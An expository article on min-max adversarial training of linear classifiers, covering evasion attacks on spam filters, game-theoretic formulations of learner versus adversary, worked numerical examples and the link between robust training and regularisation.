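# Min-max training of linear classifiers against adversaries who change the input features

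## Linear classifiers and an adversary who changes their inputs

A linear classifier takes a list of numbers x, the features of an input, and assigns the input to one of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It predicts the sign of w·x + b, where w holds a weight for each feature and b is a constant called the intercept. An adversary who can alter the features after training can change this sum, and a large enough change can flip its sign. Min-max training defends against this by choosing the weights that minimise the loss when the adversary has changed every training example, within the allowed limits, to maximise that loss.

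SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, is a linear classifier. It adds up the scores of the rules that apply to a message and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5.0 by default, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*. Each feature is 1 if its rule applies and 0 if it does not, the weight is the rule's score, and b is −5. If a message scores 6.2, its sender can get it through by rewriting it so that rules worth 1.3 points no longer apply, which lowers the score to 4.9. Apache SpamAssassin released version 4.0.2 on 30 August 2025 and regularly updates its rules as spam changes.

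Linear classifiers have also been used more recently in the safeguards of large language models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Anthropic in which a linear classifier uses the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) to screen every exchange for harmful content. Flagged exchanges go to a second stage that requires more computation. The screening adds almost no computation because its input features are activations the model has already computed. Linear classifiers are not always best for this task. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used them as a baseline and got lower error from small non-linear classifiers.

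### Why small changes add up

An adversary can combine changes to many features instead of finding one decisive feature. If the adversary adds a perturbation δ to an example x, the new score is w·x + b + w·δ, so the attack changes the score by w·δ. If each feature may move by at most ε, the adversary moves every feature by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

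Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote this shift as εmn, for n features with an average absolute weight of m. The shift grows in proportion to the number of features, even though the limit on the change to each feature stays the same. For example, an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the average absolute weight is 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the adversary's change to each pixel moves the score by 0.0125 on average, and the changes together move it by 9.8. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

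Goodfellow and his co-authors tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25, although people can still read digits altered that much. For a linear model, their perturbation is exactly the worst one within the limit, so these results give the two most important measures for this kind of defence: clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified inputs (here 98.4%), and robust accuracy, which is accuracy after the worst permitted perturbation of each input (here 1%). Robust accuracy means little without the perturbation budget and the norm used to measure it. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because the adversary is free to leave an input alone.

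### Losses, regularisation and the margin

Training rarely maximises accuracy directly, because accuracy changes only when an example crosses the decision boundary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an optimiser. The two standard substitutes both depend on an example only through its margin, y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct and grows as the example moves further onto the correct side of the boundary.

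- Hinge loss: max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))
- Logistic loss: ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

An example with a margin of 2 has a hinge loss of 0 and a logistic loss of 0.13. On the boundary the losses are 1 and 0.69, and at a margin of −2 they are 3 and 2.13. The hinge loss stays at 0 once the margin reaches 1, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling slightly as the margin grows. Both are convex in the weights, so any minimum that training finds is global. Neither loss rises as the margin grows, so an adversary can raise either one only by reducing the margin.

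To the average loss the learner usually adds a penalty on large weights, giving the objective

minimise over w and b: (average loss) + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ, the regularisation strength, sets how much the penalty counts. With the hinge loss this is the support vector machine, and with the logistic loss it is regularised logistic regression. The penalty has a geometric reading. The distance from an example to the decision boundary is its margin divided by ‖w‖ (many authors call this distance the margin too, or the geometric margin). Since the hinge loss asks only for y(w·x + b) ≥ 1, a smaller ‖w‖ leaves a wider gap between the boundary and the examples that meet the requirement.

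A squared-norm penalty already discourages the classifier from leaning on one or two features, and one might hope that this is protection enough. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, argued that it is too generic, since it spreads the weight without regard to the particular task. Min-max training puts the threat into the loss itself:

minimise over w and b: (average over examples of the largest loss that any permitted δ can cause) + λ‖w‖²

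The bracketed quantity is the average worst-case loss. What it protects against depends entirely on the word "permitted".

### What the adversary may do

The adversary here changes inputs only after the classifier has been trained. This is called an evasion attack, and an example is a spammer rewriting a message to get past a trained filter. If the spammer instead plants misleading messages in the filter's training data, that is a poisoning attack, which calls for different defences. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, lists the two as separate kinds of attack, according to the OECD's summary. Evasion is usually easier, according to Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi's *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, because poisoning often requires privileged access to the training data and its labels.

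Without a limit on its changes, the adversary could turn any spam message into a copy of a legitimate one, and no classifier could tell them apart. The most common limit is a bound ε on the size of δ in some norm. The maximum norm limits the change to each feature separately, as in the digit experiment. The Euclidean norm limits the length of the whole change, so a large change to one feature leaves less room for changes to the others. Globerson and Roweis instead limit the number of features changed, letting the adversary set up to K features of each example to zero.

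The third kind of limit puts a cost on each feature change. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assumes that a spammer disguises a message only if success is worth more than the disguise costs. In its simplest experiment, a spam message that got through was worth 20 and each added word cost 1, which in effect allowed 20 added words. Other models charge a movement cost κ for each squared unit of change. Large moves then cost disproportionately more than small ones, so the adversary does best to spread the change over many features. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) shows that when the cost is proportional to the distance moved and the features are continuous, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Limits that look equally reasonable can therefore lead to quite different attacks on the same classifier.

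The strength of an attack also depends on whether the adversary can tailor the change to each example. A perturbation δ is specific to one example, while a shared shift α applies to a whole group, such as all spam. The shared shift is the weaker attack for the same budget, because an adversary who can choose each δ separately can also choose the same δ for every example. Some models let the adversary change only one class. Dalvi and colleagues allowed changes only to spam because they reasonably assumed that people who send ordinary mail do not disguise it, whereas robust accuracy as defined above counts perturbations of both classes.

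These models tend to assume that the adversary knows the weights. Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who doesn't, but who can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 yes-or-no features, and gave the attacker only lists of English words to add or remove. The median disguise took between 10 and 34 word changes, depending on the filter and the word list, and in more than half of the runs the number of changes was within 17% of the minimum possible. The attacker needed many queries, with medians from about 9,000 to 261,000. The figures also leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a first useful word (16% for one filter, 28% for the other). Still, secrecy gave these filters only limited protection. The filter with more large weights was easier to evade, because a few well-chosen words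 could change its decision.

### Who moves first

The rest of the discussion uses terms from game theory. Suppose a learner can train a spam filter to rely on the word "free", rely on the word "pills", or split its weight between them, and a spammer has time to disguise one of the two words. The entries below are invented percentages of spam that gets through the filter, which the learner tries to minimize and the spammer tries to maximize.

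| | Spammer disguises "free" | Spammer disguises "pills" |
|---|---|---|
| Filter relies on "free" | 40 | 10 |
| Filter relies on "pills" | 5 | 30 |
| Filter splits its weight | 20 | 20 |

If the learner commits first, the spammer picks the highest entry in the learner's row, 40, 30 or 20. The learner therefore does best to split the weight and lose 20%, which is the min-max solution. If the spammer commits first, the learner picks the lowest entry in the spammer's column, 5 or 10. The spammer therefore does best to disguise "pills" and get 10% through, which is the max-min solution. The second player's choice is called a best response because it is optimal given the first player's choice. Games in which a leader commits and a follower responds are called Stackelberg games.

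The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, in this table or in any other. Write L(w, a) for the loss when the learner plays w and the adversary plays a. For any particular pair w′ and a′,

min over w of L(w, a′) ≤ L(w′, a′) ≤ max over a of L(w′, a).

The left side is the loss the adversary is guaranteed by committing to a′, and the right side is the most the learner can lose by committing to w′. The inequality holds for every pair, so it holds when each player makes its best commitment. Moving second is never worse than moving first, because the second player has seen the first player's choice.

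The right order of moves depends on the application. Zhou and colleagues observe that a mail provider releases its filter along with its service, and spammers can then study the filter by sending messages. In that case the learner moves first, and min-max is the cautious choice. In Liu and Chawla's 2010 game, the adversary moves first, which suits a learner who can retrain after seeing the attack.

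A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. When a game of directly opposed interests has one, max-min and min-max are equal, so the order of play doesn't affect the result. The game in the table has no such equilibrium. If the filter relies on "free", the spammer disguises that word, so the learner switches to "pills". The spammer then disguises "pills" instead, and the learner switches back to "free". Dalvi and colleagues found the same cycle when they let both sides keep adapting. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, which made those words common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped counting them as evidence that a message was legitimate. The spammer then dropped them, and they became useful again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two values.

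### The first adversary-aware classifiers

That experiment extended the work that first treated classification as a game. Dalvi and colleagues started from a naive Bayes filter, which is linear because it adds up the evidence from each word. They worked out the lowest-cost disguise for every spam message, then derived the best filter against those disguises. On a corpus of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam ones, with the mildest of their penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before any attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. The new filter missed 93. It had a large advantage, because its design relied on knowing the spammer's costs and the spammer did not know that it existed. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, fairly describe the procedure as the first two steps of a sequence of best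 responses, which stops some way short of an equilibrium.

Minimax classifiers are slightly older and were first designed to handle uncertainty about the data rather than an adversary such as a spammer. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assumed that the learner knows only the mean and covariance of each class, and chose the linear boundary with the lowest worst-case error over all distributions that match them. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis (2003) minimised the worst-case loss when each training point may lie anywhere within given intervals. Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered the worst case at test time, when an adversary deletes the features whose removal most harms the current classifier.

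## The max-min game in which the adversary pays to move the data

Globerson and Roweis let their adversary delete a fixed number of features. Liu and Chawla (2010) let theirs shift the data by any amount but penalize it for the distance, so the size of the attack depends on how much more damage moving the data further would do. The adversary commits to a shift first, and the learner then trains on the shifted data.

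Earlier games with this order of play relied on random search. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, tried one transformation of the data after another, found the best classifier against each, and looked for the transformation that gave the adversary the highest payoff. Liu and Chawla's 2009 game also used random search, which is slow when each candidate requires training a new classifier. Liu and Chawla's 2010 game instead uses an objective that standard optimisers can handle. It also assumes less knowledge. Zhou and colleagues point out that it requires only the adversary's payoff function, whereas Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's.

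### The objective

The adversary chooses one shared shift α, the learner chooses the weights w, and the game is

maximise over α, minimise over w: −κ‖α‖² + λ‖w‖² + C Σ loss(yᵢ, w·(xᵢ + α))

The sum is the total logistic or hinge loss on the n training examples after each example xᵢ has moved to xᵢ + α. C sets the weight of this loss relative to the other two terms. Liu and Chawla use C = 1/n, which turns the sum into an average.

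The first term is the penalty on the adversary's movement (Liu and Chawla write κ as λ′). The adversary stops where a further step would add more to the penalty than to the loss. The penalty applies once to the shared shift, however many examples it moves. If C stayed the same while the data set grew, the penalty would shrink relative to the loss the shift adds, and setting C = 1/n prevents that.

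The middle term is the learner's usual penalty on large weights. It also counts towards the adversary's payoff, which makes the game zero-sum. Including it there is a mathematical convenience, since a spammer doesn't care how large a filter's weights are. For a fixed w the term is constant, so it doesn't change the adversary's best shift. It does affect an adversary who plans for the learner's reply, because such an adversary gains from shifts that force the learner to use larger weights.

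The learner can always set w = 0, which gives every example a logistic loss of ln 2, about 0.69, wherever the data are. With C = 1/n, this limits the adversary's payoff after the learner's reply to at most ln 2 − κ‖α‖². Leaving the data alone yields more than 0, so an adversary who moves first should never move the data so far that κ‖α‖² exceeds ln 2. For the hinge loss, the limit is 1.

### The algorithm and a run in two dimensions

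Liu and Chawla solve the game by letting the two sides take turns:

1. Fit w to the original data, as in ordinary regularised training.
2. Hold w fixed and find the shift α that maximises the adversary's payoff.
3. Hold α fixed and refit w to the shifted data.
4. If the adversary's payoff has risen, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the formula, the adversary moves first and should choose α with the learner's refit in mind, but in step 2 it responds to weights that are already fixed, as the second player would. The difference disappears if the procedure reaches a Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game solves both the max-min and the min-max problem. However, step 4 checks only whether the payoff has stopped rising, which can happen without an equilibrium, and the alternating updates can also cycle.

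Liu and Chawla demonstrated the procedure on two classes of points in the plane, with means at (1, 4) and (4, 1). Over eight rounds, the adversary's payoff rose from 0 to 0.2696, and the final shift was about (1.41, −2.43). This shift moved the first class's mean to about (2.41, 1.57), past the line midway between the two original means, and reduced the distance between the class means from 4.24 to 1.69. The adversary did not merge the classes completely, as expected when each further step adds a larger penalty than the last.

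The payoffs don't fit the objective at κ = 1/2, the value that Liu and Chawla give. The squared length of the final shift is 7.89, so the penalty for it would be 3.95. The learner can always keep the rest of the objective to at most 0.69, or 1 with the hinge loss, so the payoff after a refit would be well below zero. The run must have used a smaller κ or calculated the payoff in some other way. The starting payoff of 0 also suggests a different calculation, because the objective is positive before any data move. The run still illustrates the direction of the attack well, but its payoffs are not evidence about the game at κ = 1/2.

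### Which examples move

The formula adds α to every example, but Liu and Chawla's figures and table shift only the positive class, which represents spam or other malicious inputs. These are different games, and the difference between them depends on the intercept, which the formula omits.

Suppose the learner has an intercept b with no penalty on it, and the adversary shifts both classes by α. The score of each example becomes

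w·(x + α) + b = w·x + (b + w·α).

The shift adds the same number, w·α, to every score. The learner can subtract it from b, keep the same w and get the same loss as before. The adversary then incurs the penalty κ‖α‖² without increasing the learner's loss, so its best choice as first mover is α = 0, and the game reduces to ordinary training.

Without an intercept, a shift shared by both classes can do harm, but only because the decision boundary has to pass through the origin. The class means in the run are (1, 4) and (4, 1), and the best boundary through the origin is 2.12 from each. If both classes shift by (3, −3), the means move to (4, 1) and (7, −2). They are as far apart as before, but the best boundary through the origin is now only 1.36 from each. The learner could remove this restriction by adding an intercept, which would restore the distance to 2.12.

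When only the positive class moves, the shift brings the classes closer together. Changing the intercept b no longer solves the problem, because it only trades errors on one class for errors on the other. This version suits spam filtering. In the formula, xᵢ replaces xᵢ + α for every negative example.

### Whether the adversary's problem is concave

Liu and Chawla describe the objective as concave in α and the solution as a Nash equilibrium. If the objective is concave, an adversary that can't improve its payoff with a small change to α can't improve it with a large one either. The movement cost term, −κ‖α‖², is concave, but the loss, which the adversary is maximising, is convex in α. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out more generally that when the adversary's loss is the negative of the learner's, the two can't both be convex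 unless they are linear. Whether the whole objective is concave therefore depends on whether the movement cost term curves down more sharply than the loss curves up.

For the logistic loss, the second derivatives settle the matter. Write σᵢ for the probability that the classifier gives to the positive class for the shifted example, 1/(1 + exp(−w·(xᵢ + α))). Differentiating the loss of example i twice with respect to α gives σᵢ(1 − σᵢ) wwᵀ, where wwᵀ is the matrix of products of pairs of weights. The label drops out because yᵢ² = 1. The matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective, its Hessian, is

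−2κI + C Σ σᵢ(1 − σᵢ) wwᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. In any direction at right angles to w, the second term vanishes and the curvature is −2κ. Along w, the curvature is −2κ + C Σ σᵢ(1 − σᵢ)‖w‖². The objective is therefore strictly concave in α if

C Σ σᵢ(1 − σᵢ)‖w‖² < 2κ for every α.

The product σᵢ(1 − σᵢ) is at most 1/4, which it reaches when the example lies on the decision boundary. With C = 1/n the left side is at most ‖w‖²/4, and with κ = 1/2 the right side is 1, so the condition holds whenever ‖w‖² < 4. If the adversary moves only the positive class, and that class makes up half the data, the sum covers half as many examples and ‖w‖² < 8 is enough.

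The learner's own penalty keeps the weights within this limit. Since w = 0 gives an objective of ln 2 before movement costs, no best response can have a penalty λ‖w‖² above ln 2. With λ = 1/2, every refit gives ‖w‖² of at most 2 ln 2, about 1.39. Liu and Chawla's description is therefore correct for the logistic loss at these settings, although it does not hold for all weights or all prices. More generally, with C = 1/n, the argument works whenever

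κλ > (ln 2)/8 ≈ 0.087,

or about 0.043 if half the examples move. Cheap movement therefore requires stronger regularisation.

The two-dimensional run may fall outside this range. If it used the logistic loss and its payoff of 0.2696 is the full objective after a refit, κ was at most 0.054. With λ = 1/2, the product λκ is at most 0.027, which is too small for the argument to guarantee concavity. The objective might still have been concave, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

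The hinge loss fails the concavity test for every finite κ because it has a kink where an example's margin is 1. As the adversary pushes the example past that point, the slope of the objective along w jumps by C‖w‖, and the movement penalty can't cancel the jump because its own slope changes gradually. A smoothed hinge avoids this jump. If a curve replaces the kink over an interval of margins of width h, the second derivative of the loss is at most 1/h, and with C = 1/n, ‖w‖² below 2κh is enough for concavity.

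### A hinge game without an equilibrium

The kink can remove the equilibrium altogether. Consider a game with one positive example at x = 1, a single weight w and no intercept. Set κ = 4/3, λ = 1/8 and C = 1, so the objective is

−(4/3)α² + w²/8 + max(0, 1 − w(1 + α)).

If the adversary moves first, its best shift is α = −0.6, which puts the example at 0.4. The learner's best response is w = 1.6. The loss is then 0.36, the penalty on the weight is 0.32 and the movement cost is 0.48, which gives the adversary a payoff of 0.20.

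Once the learner has chosen w = 1.6, however, the adversary would do better to leave the example where it was. At its original position, the example has a margin of 1.6 and no loss. Leaving it there gives up a loss of 0.36 but saves a cost of 0.48, so the adversary's payoff rises to 0.32. The max-min solution is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

If the learner moves first, its best weight is 4/3. The adversary can then get at most 0.222, either by leaving the example alone or by shifting it by −0.5. The max-min value (0.20) is below the min-max value (0.222), so the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

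A check that searches only nearby choices could miss this. With w = 1.6, the adversary's payoff has one peak at α = −0.6 and a higher one at α = 0, with a dip between them at −0.375, where the margin is exactly 1. Any small change from −0.6 makes the adversary worse off, so the check would report that neither side can gain by changing its choice. Liu and Chawla's procedure with exact best responses fails differently, with the weight alternating between 1 and 1.6 until the stopping rule ends the run.

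Hinge games can still have equilibria. With the same single example and κ = λ = 1/2, the pair α = −0.5 and w = 0.5 is an equilibrium, and both orders of play give 0.75. But the kink in the hinge loss removes the guarantee, so anyone who reports an equilibrium for a hinge-loss classifier has to check it directly by searching all possible shifts against the final weights.

### When the order of play makes no difference

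Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, gives general conditions under which max-min and min-max are equal. Applied to this game, they are:

- The set of possible shifts and the set of possible weights are both convex, and at least one of them is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- For any fixed w, the objective is quasi-concave in α: the shifts that give the adversary at least a certain payoff always form a convex set.
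- For any fixed α, the objective is quasi-convex in w: the weights that hold the objective to a certain level or below always form a convex set.
- The objective is upper semicontinuous in α and lower semicontinuous in w. Any continuous function meets this condition.

The two peaks rule out using the theorem, though a kink alone would not, because quasi-concavity is weaker than concavity. In the hinge game with w = 1.6, the shifts that give the adversary a payoff of at least 0.20 include −0.6 and 0 but not −0.375, so they don't form a convex set.

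The logistic game with κ = λ = 1/2 and C = 1/n meets the theorem's conditions once the learner's weights are restricted. Neither player's set is bounded, but every best response of the learner has ‖w‖² of at most 2 ln 2. Restricting the learner to weights within that limit makes its set compact. The objective is convex in w and concave in α, so by the theorem max-min equals min-max in the restricted game. Lifting the restriction leaves max-min unchanged, because the learner's best responses were all allowed. It could only lower min-max, which can never fall below max-min, so the two values are equal in the original game too.

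The argument changes slightly when the intercept is unpenalised, because the intercept then has no bound. Moving the data changes the average loss by at most ‖w‖ per unit of distance, while the marginal cost is 2κ‖α‖, so the adversary never gains by shifting the data further than ‖w‖/(2κ). With the weights restricted as before, the useful shifts form a bounded set, which can serve as the compact set instead.

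In both cases the game has exactly one equilibrium, because the objective is strictly convex in w and strictly concave in α. The same weights are then optimal whether the learner moves first or second.

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied games in which both sides move simultaneously and their interests need not be directly opposed. They proved that an equilibrium exists if both players' losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable, their regularisers are strongly convex, and their sets of choices are compact and convex. The plain hinge loss fails these conditions, though a smoothed version can meet them. Any zero-sum game with a logistic loss also fails them because the adversary's loss is then concave, which is why Liu and Chawla's game needs the separate argument above.

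Brückner and colleagues showed that the equilibrium is unique under further conditions, one of which sets a minimum for the product of the two sides' regularisation parameters. The condition on κλ has the same form. In both games, if the adversary is penalised only lightly for moving the data, the learner has to regularise strongly to meet the condition.

Uniqueness matters more in their setting. Brückner and colleagues warn that if a game has several equilibria and each side plays its part of a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either. That can't happen in a zero-sum game, because a learner that plays its part of any equilibrium loses at most the value of the game, whatever the adversary does.

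### Who moves first in practice

When the two values differ, the choice of who moves first is an assumption about the application. Someone attacking a deployed filter moves second, so Brückner and Scheffer put the learner first. They object that in the games of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues and of Liu and Chawla (2009), the adversary reveals how the data will change before the learner commits, so the learner only has to train on the transformed data. The objection applies equally to the 2010 game.

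Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues defend their order of moves by arguing that the contest continues after deployment. In their account, the adversary knows about the classifier already in use and changes the data, and the learner notices and retunes. They give the example of a system that flags a computer as infected if it sends more than a certain number of emails a day. Malware authors respond by sending fewer, and the operator then lowers the threshold. Both sides stop adjusting when a lower threshold would flag too many uninfected machines and sending even less spam would not be worthwhile for the malware authors.

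This makes the adversary-first game useful for predicting how well a feature will work in the long run. In *Adversarial Data Mining*, Kantarcioglu and Xi compare three normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes and a mean of 1 for legitimate inputs. The third column below gives the adversary's penalty per unit of change. The error before any attack follows from the distance between the means.

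| Feature | Mean for malicious inputs | Penalty | Error before attack | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Third | 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The third feature separates the classes best at first but worst at equilibrium, because the adversary can change it without penalty. The penalty for changing the first feature is so high that the attack makes almost no difference. The second feature does best at equilibrium, which a designer would miss by comparing only the initial error rates or only the penalties.

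These forecasts describe the situation after the learner has retrained, so they leave out the harm done between the start of an attack and the retraining. They also assume that the adversary doesn't respond to the new classifier by changing the data again. This approximation may be reasonable for a filter that its operator updates within hours, but it is poor for software that stays unchanged on customers' machines for months, where the min-max solution is safer.

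Brückner and colleagues argue that neither order of play fits every case. They think that assuming the attacker knows the whole model is usually too pessimistic, since email providers and credit card companies don't publish full descriptions of their defences. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, though, secrecy gave only limited protection. If the learner can add each attack to its training data and update the model, Brückner and colleagues prefer to treat the contest as a series of simultaneous games.

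For the logistic game at Liu and Chawla's settings, the dispute doesn't affect the choice of weights, because both orders of play lead to the same ones. But those weights are optimal only against a shared shift, and the equilibrium gives no guarantee against a spammer who edits each message separately.

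## Solving the adversary's problem exactly, and the penalty on the weights that results

A spammer who edits each message separately can pick the worst change for every one. For a linear classifier, this makes the learner's problem easier than if all messages shared a single shift. When the learner commits first and each example has its own budget, a short formula gives the most damage the adversary can do, and the learner can minimise that formula directly.

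### The worst change within a budget

The adversary maximizes the hinge or logistic loss by making the margin, y(w·x + b), as small as possible. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y w·δ, so the adversary chooses the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes this number as negative as possible.

The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value of w·u over all vectors u with norm at most 1. With a budget of ε instead of 1, the largest value is ε‖w‖*. If a perturbation is within the budget, so is its negative, so the adversary can lower the margin by exactly ε‖w‖* whichever label the example has. The worst-case loss is

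max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of f(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = f(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*),

where f(m) is the hinge or logistic loss at a margin of m. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove this for every loss that falls as the margin grows. The choice of loss therefore has no effect on the attack.

The choice of norm affects the penalty on the weights. Suppose a classifier has w = (1, 2) and b = 0, and the adversary has a budget of ε = 0.7. Before any attack, an example x = (2, 0.25) with label +1 has a score of 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5.

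| What the budget limits | ‖w‖* | Worst δ | Score | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | 0.079 |
| Change to each feature (maximum norm) | 3 | (−0.7, −0.7) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.513 |
| Length of the change (Euclidean norm) | 2.24 | (−0.31, −0.63) | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.331 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | 2 | (0, −0.7) | 1.1 | 0 | 0.287 |

Under per-feature bounds, the adversary moves both features by the full 0.7, and ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights. Under a Euclidean budget, it moves the example along w, and ‖w‖* is the ordinary length of w. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the adversary spends the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight, and ‖w‖* is that absolute weight.

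The classifier still gets this example right in every row. The prediction flips when the budget reaches the score divided by ‖w‖*, which is 0.83 for per-feature bounds, 1.12 for the Euclidean norm and 1.25 for the sum. The formula assumes that features can take any value. If a pixel can't go below 0, or a word is either present or absent, some of these changes are impossible and the formula overstates the damage.

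The worst perturbation is one fixed vector multiplied by the label y, so it depends on the example only through its label (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019, *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*). If the adversary changes only spam, adding the same vector of norm ε to every spam message can therefore do as much damage as editing each message separately within the same budget. A shared shift is weaker when the adversary changes both classes, because the worst separate edits push the classes towards each other and a shared shift can't. It can also be weaker under limits other than a norm budget, such as the deletion limit below.

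### Why training becomes ordinary minimisation

With the formula in place of the inner maximum, the min-max objective becomes

minimise over w and b: (average of f(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖*)) + λ‖w‖².

The objective no longer contains a maximization over perturbations, and it is convex. For any fixed set of perturbations, the average loss is a convex function of w and b. The worst-case loss is the pointwise maximum of these functions, and a pointwise maximum of convex functions is convex. Any local minimum of the adversarial objective is therefore a global minimum, as in ordinary training.

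The learner moves first and the formula gives the adversary's global best response, so this approach does not require the adversary's problem to be concave. The kink in the hinge loss, which could remove the equilibrium of the max-min game, is therefore not a problem here.

The dual norm adds kinks of its own. The sum of absolute weights has one wherever a weight is 0, so a solver needs a rule for the slope there. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), which studies gradient descent on the logistic version with per-feature bounds, sets this slope to 0. For a neural network, the formula is only an approximation because the score is not linear in the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the same attack for any differentiable loss by replacing the loss with its linear approximation around the input.

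### Charging the adversary for movement instead

If Liu and Chawla's adversary pays the movement cost κ separately for each example and the learner moves first, the hinge loss again gives an exact answer. The adversary chooses δ to maximise

max(0, 1 − y(w·(x + δ) + b)) − κ‖δ‖²,

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length. If the move leaves the loss at 0, the adversary does best to stay put, and its payoff is 0. If the loss is positive, the payoff is

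1 − y(w·x + b) − y w·δ − κ‖δ‖².

The derivative with respect to δ is −yw − 2κδ, which is zero at δ = −yw/(2κ). This move lowers the margin by ‖w‖²/(2κ) and costs ‖w‖²/(4κ), so the adversary gains ‖w‖²/(4κ) on balance. It takes the better of the two options, and its payoff is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ‖w‖²/(4κ)).

In the worked example ‖w‖² is 5 and 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the attack is worthwhile only if 5/(4κ) exceeds 1.5, so κ must be below 0.83. At κ = 1 the adversary does nothing. At κ = 0.5 it moves the example by (−1, −2), which takes the score from 2.5 to −2.5. The hinge loss is then 3.5, and subtracting the movement term of 2.5 leaves a payoff of 1. When κ falls just below 0.83, the adversary jumps from no movement to a move of length 1.34, which takes the score to about −0.5.

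In this zero-sum game, the learner minimises the adversary's payoff, which is 1, even though the learner's own loss is 3.5. The payoff is convex in the weights because ‖w‖² is convex, so training is again a minimisation problem. If every example stays on the sloping part of the hinge loss, the result is an ordinary support vector machine with λ increased by 1/(4κ). Examples with a margin above 1 + ‖w‖²/(4κ) add nothing to this penalty.

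The logistic loss has no such formula. The adversary still moves the input along w, with δ = −p y w/(2κ), but p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class after the move, so it depends on δ. A search over one number finds δ, and the adversary's problem is concave if ‖w‖² is below 8κ.

### A penalty inside the loss and a penalty outside it

The per-feature defence resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights to the loss. Regularisation uses f(m) + ε‖w‖*, where m is the margin, while min-max training subtracts the penalty from the margin inside the loss, giving f(m − ε‖w‖*). For either choice of f, the loss falls by at most 1 when the margin grows by 1, so the regularised loss is always at least as large as the min-max loss.

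With w = (1, 2) and a per-feature budget of 0.7, ε‖w‖* is 2.1. Regularisation adds 2.1 to the loss of every example. When the 2.1 is inside the logistic loss, the increase depends on the margin. The loss rises by 2.09 at a margin of −5, 1.52 at 0, 0.43 at 2.5 (the margin in the worked example) and 0.0003 at 10. The penalty is therefore substantial for examples that are misclassified or near the boundary, and shrinks towards zero for those classified correctly by a wide margin.

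Goodfellow and colleagues made this comparison for logistic regression and concluded that L1 regularisation is the more pessimistic method, because its penalty never disappears. They warned that if the model already fits the data poorly, the inside penalty remains and worsens the fit. In their neural networks for handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An L1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, which left the training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

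*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) disputes how much it matters whether the penalty sits inside or outside the loss. A randomly initialised model fits poorly, so its examples spend much of training on the nearly straight part of the loss, where the inside penalty acts as if it were outside. The paper also argues that a penalty that never switches off is not a disadvantage if one tunes its coefficient. This is partly right, but a single coefficient can't treat examples differently according to their margins.

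For the hinge loss, Khim and Loh's analysis implies that the average worst-case loss is at most the ordinary average loss plus ε‖w‖* times the share of examples whose worst-case loss is positive. If that share is 5%, the penalty is at most a twentieth of what regularisation with coefficient ε would impose.

### When a support vector machine is already the min-max solution

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, describe an adversary for whom the outside penalty is exactly right. This adversary has one budget c for the whole training set:

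‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c.

If no linear classifier separates the two classes, then for every w and b

max over permitted δ₁, …, δₙ of Σ hinge loss = Σ ordinary hinge loss + c‖w‖*.

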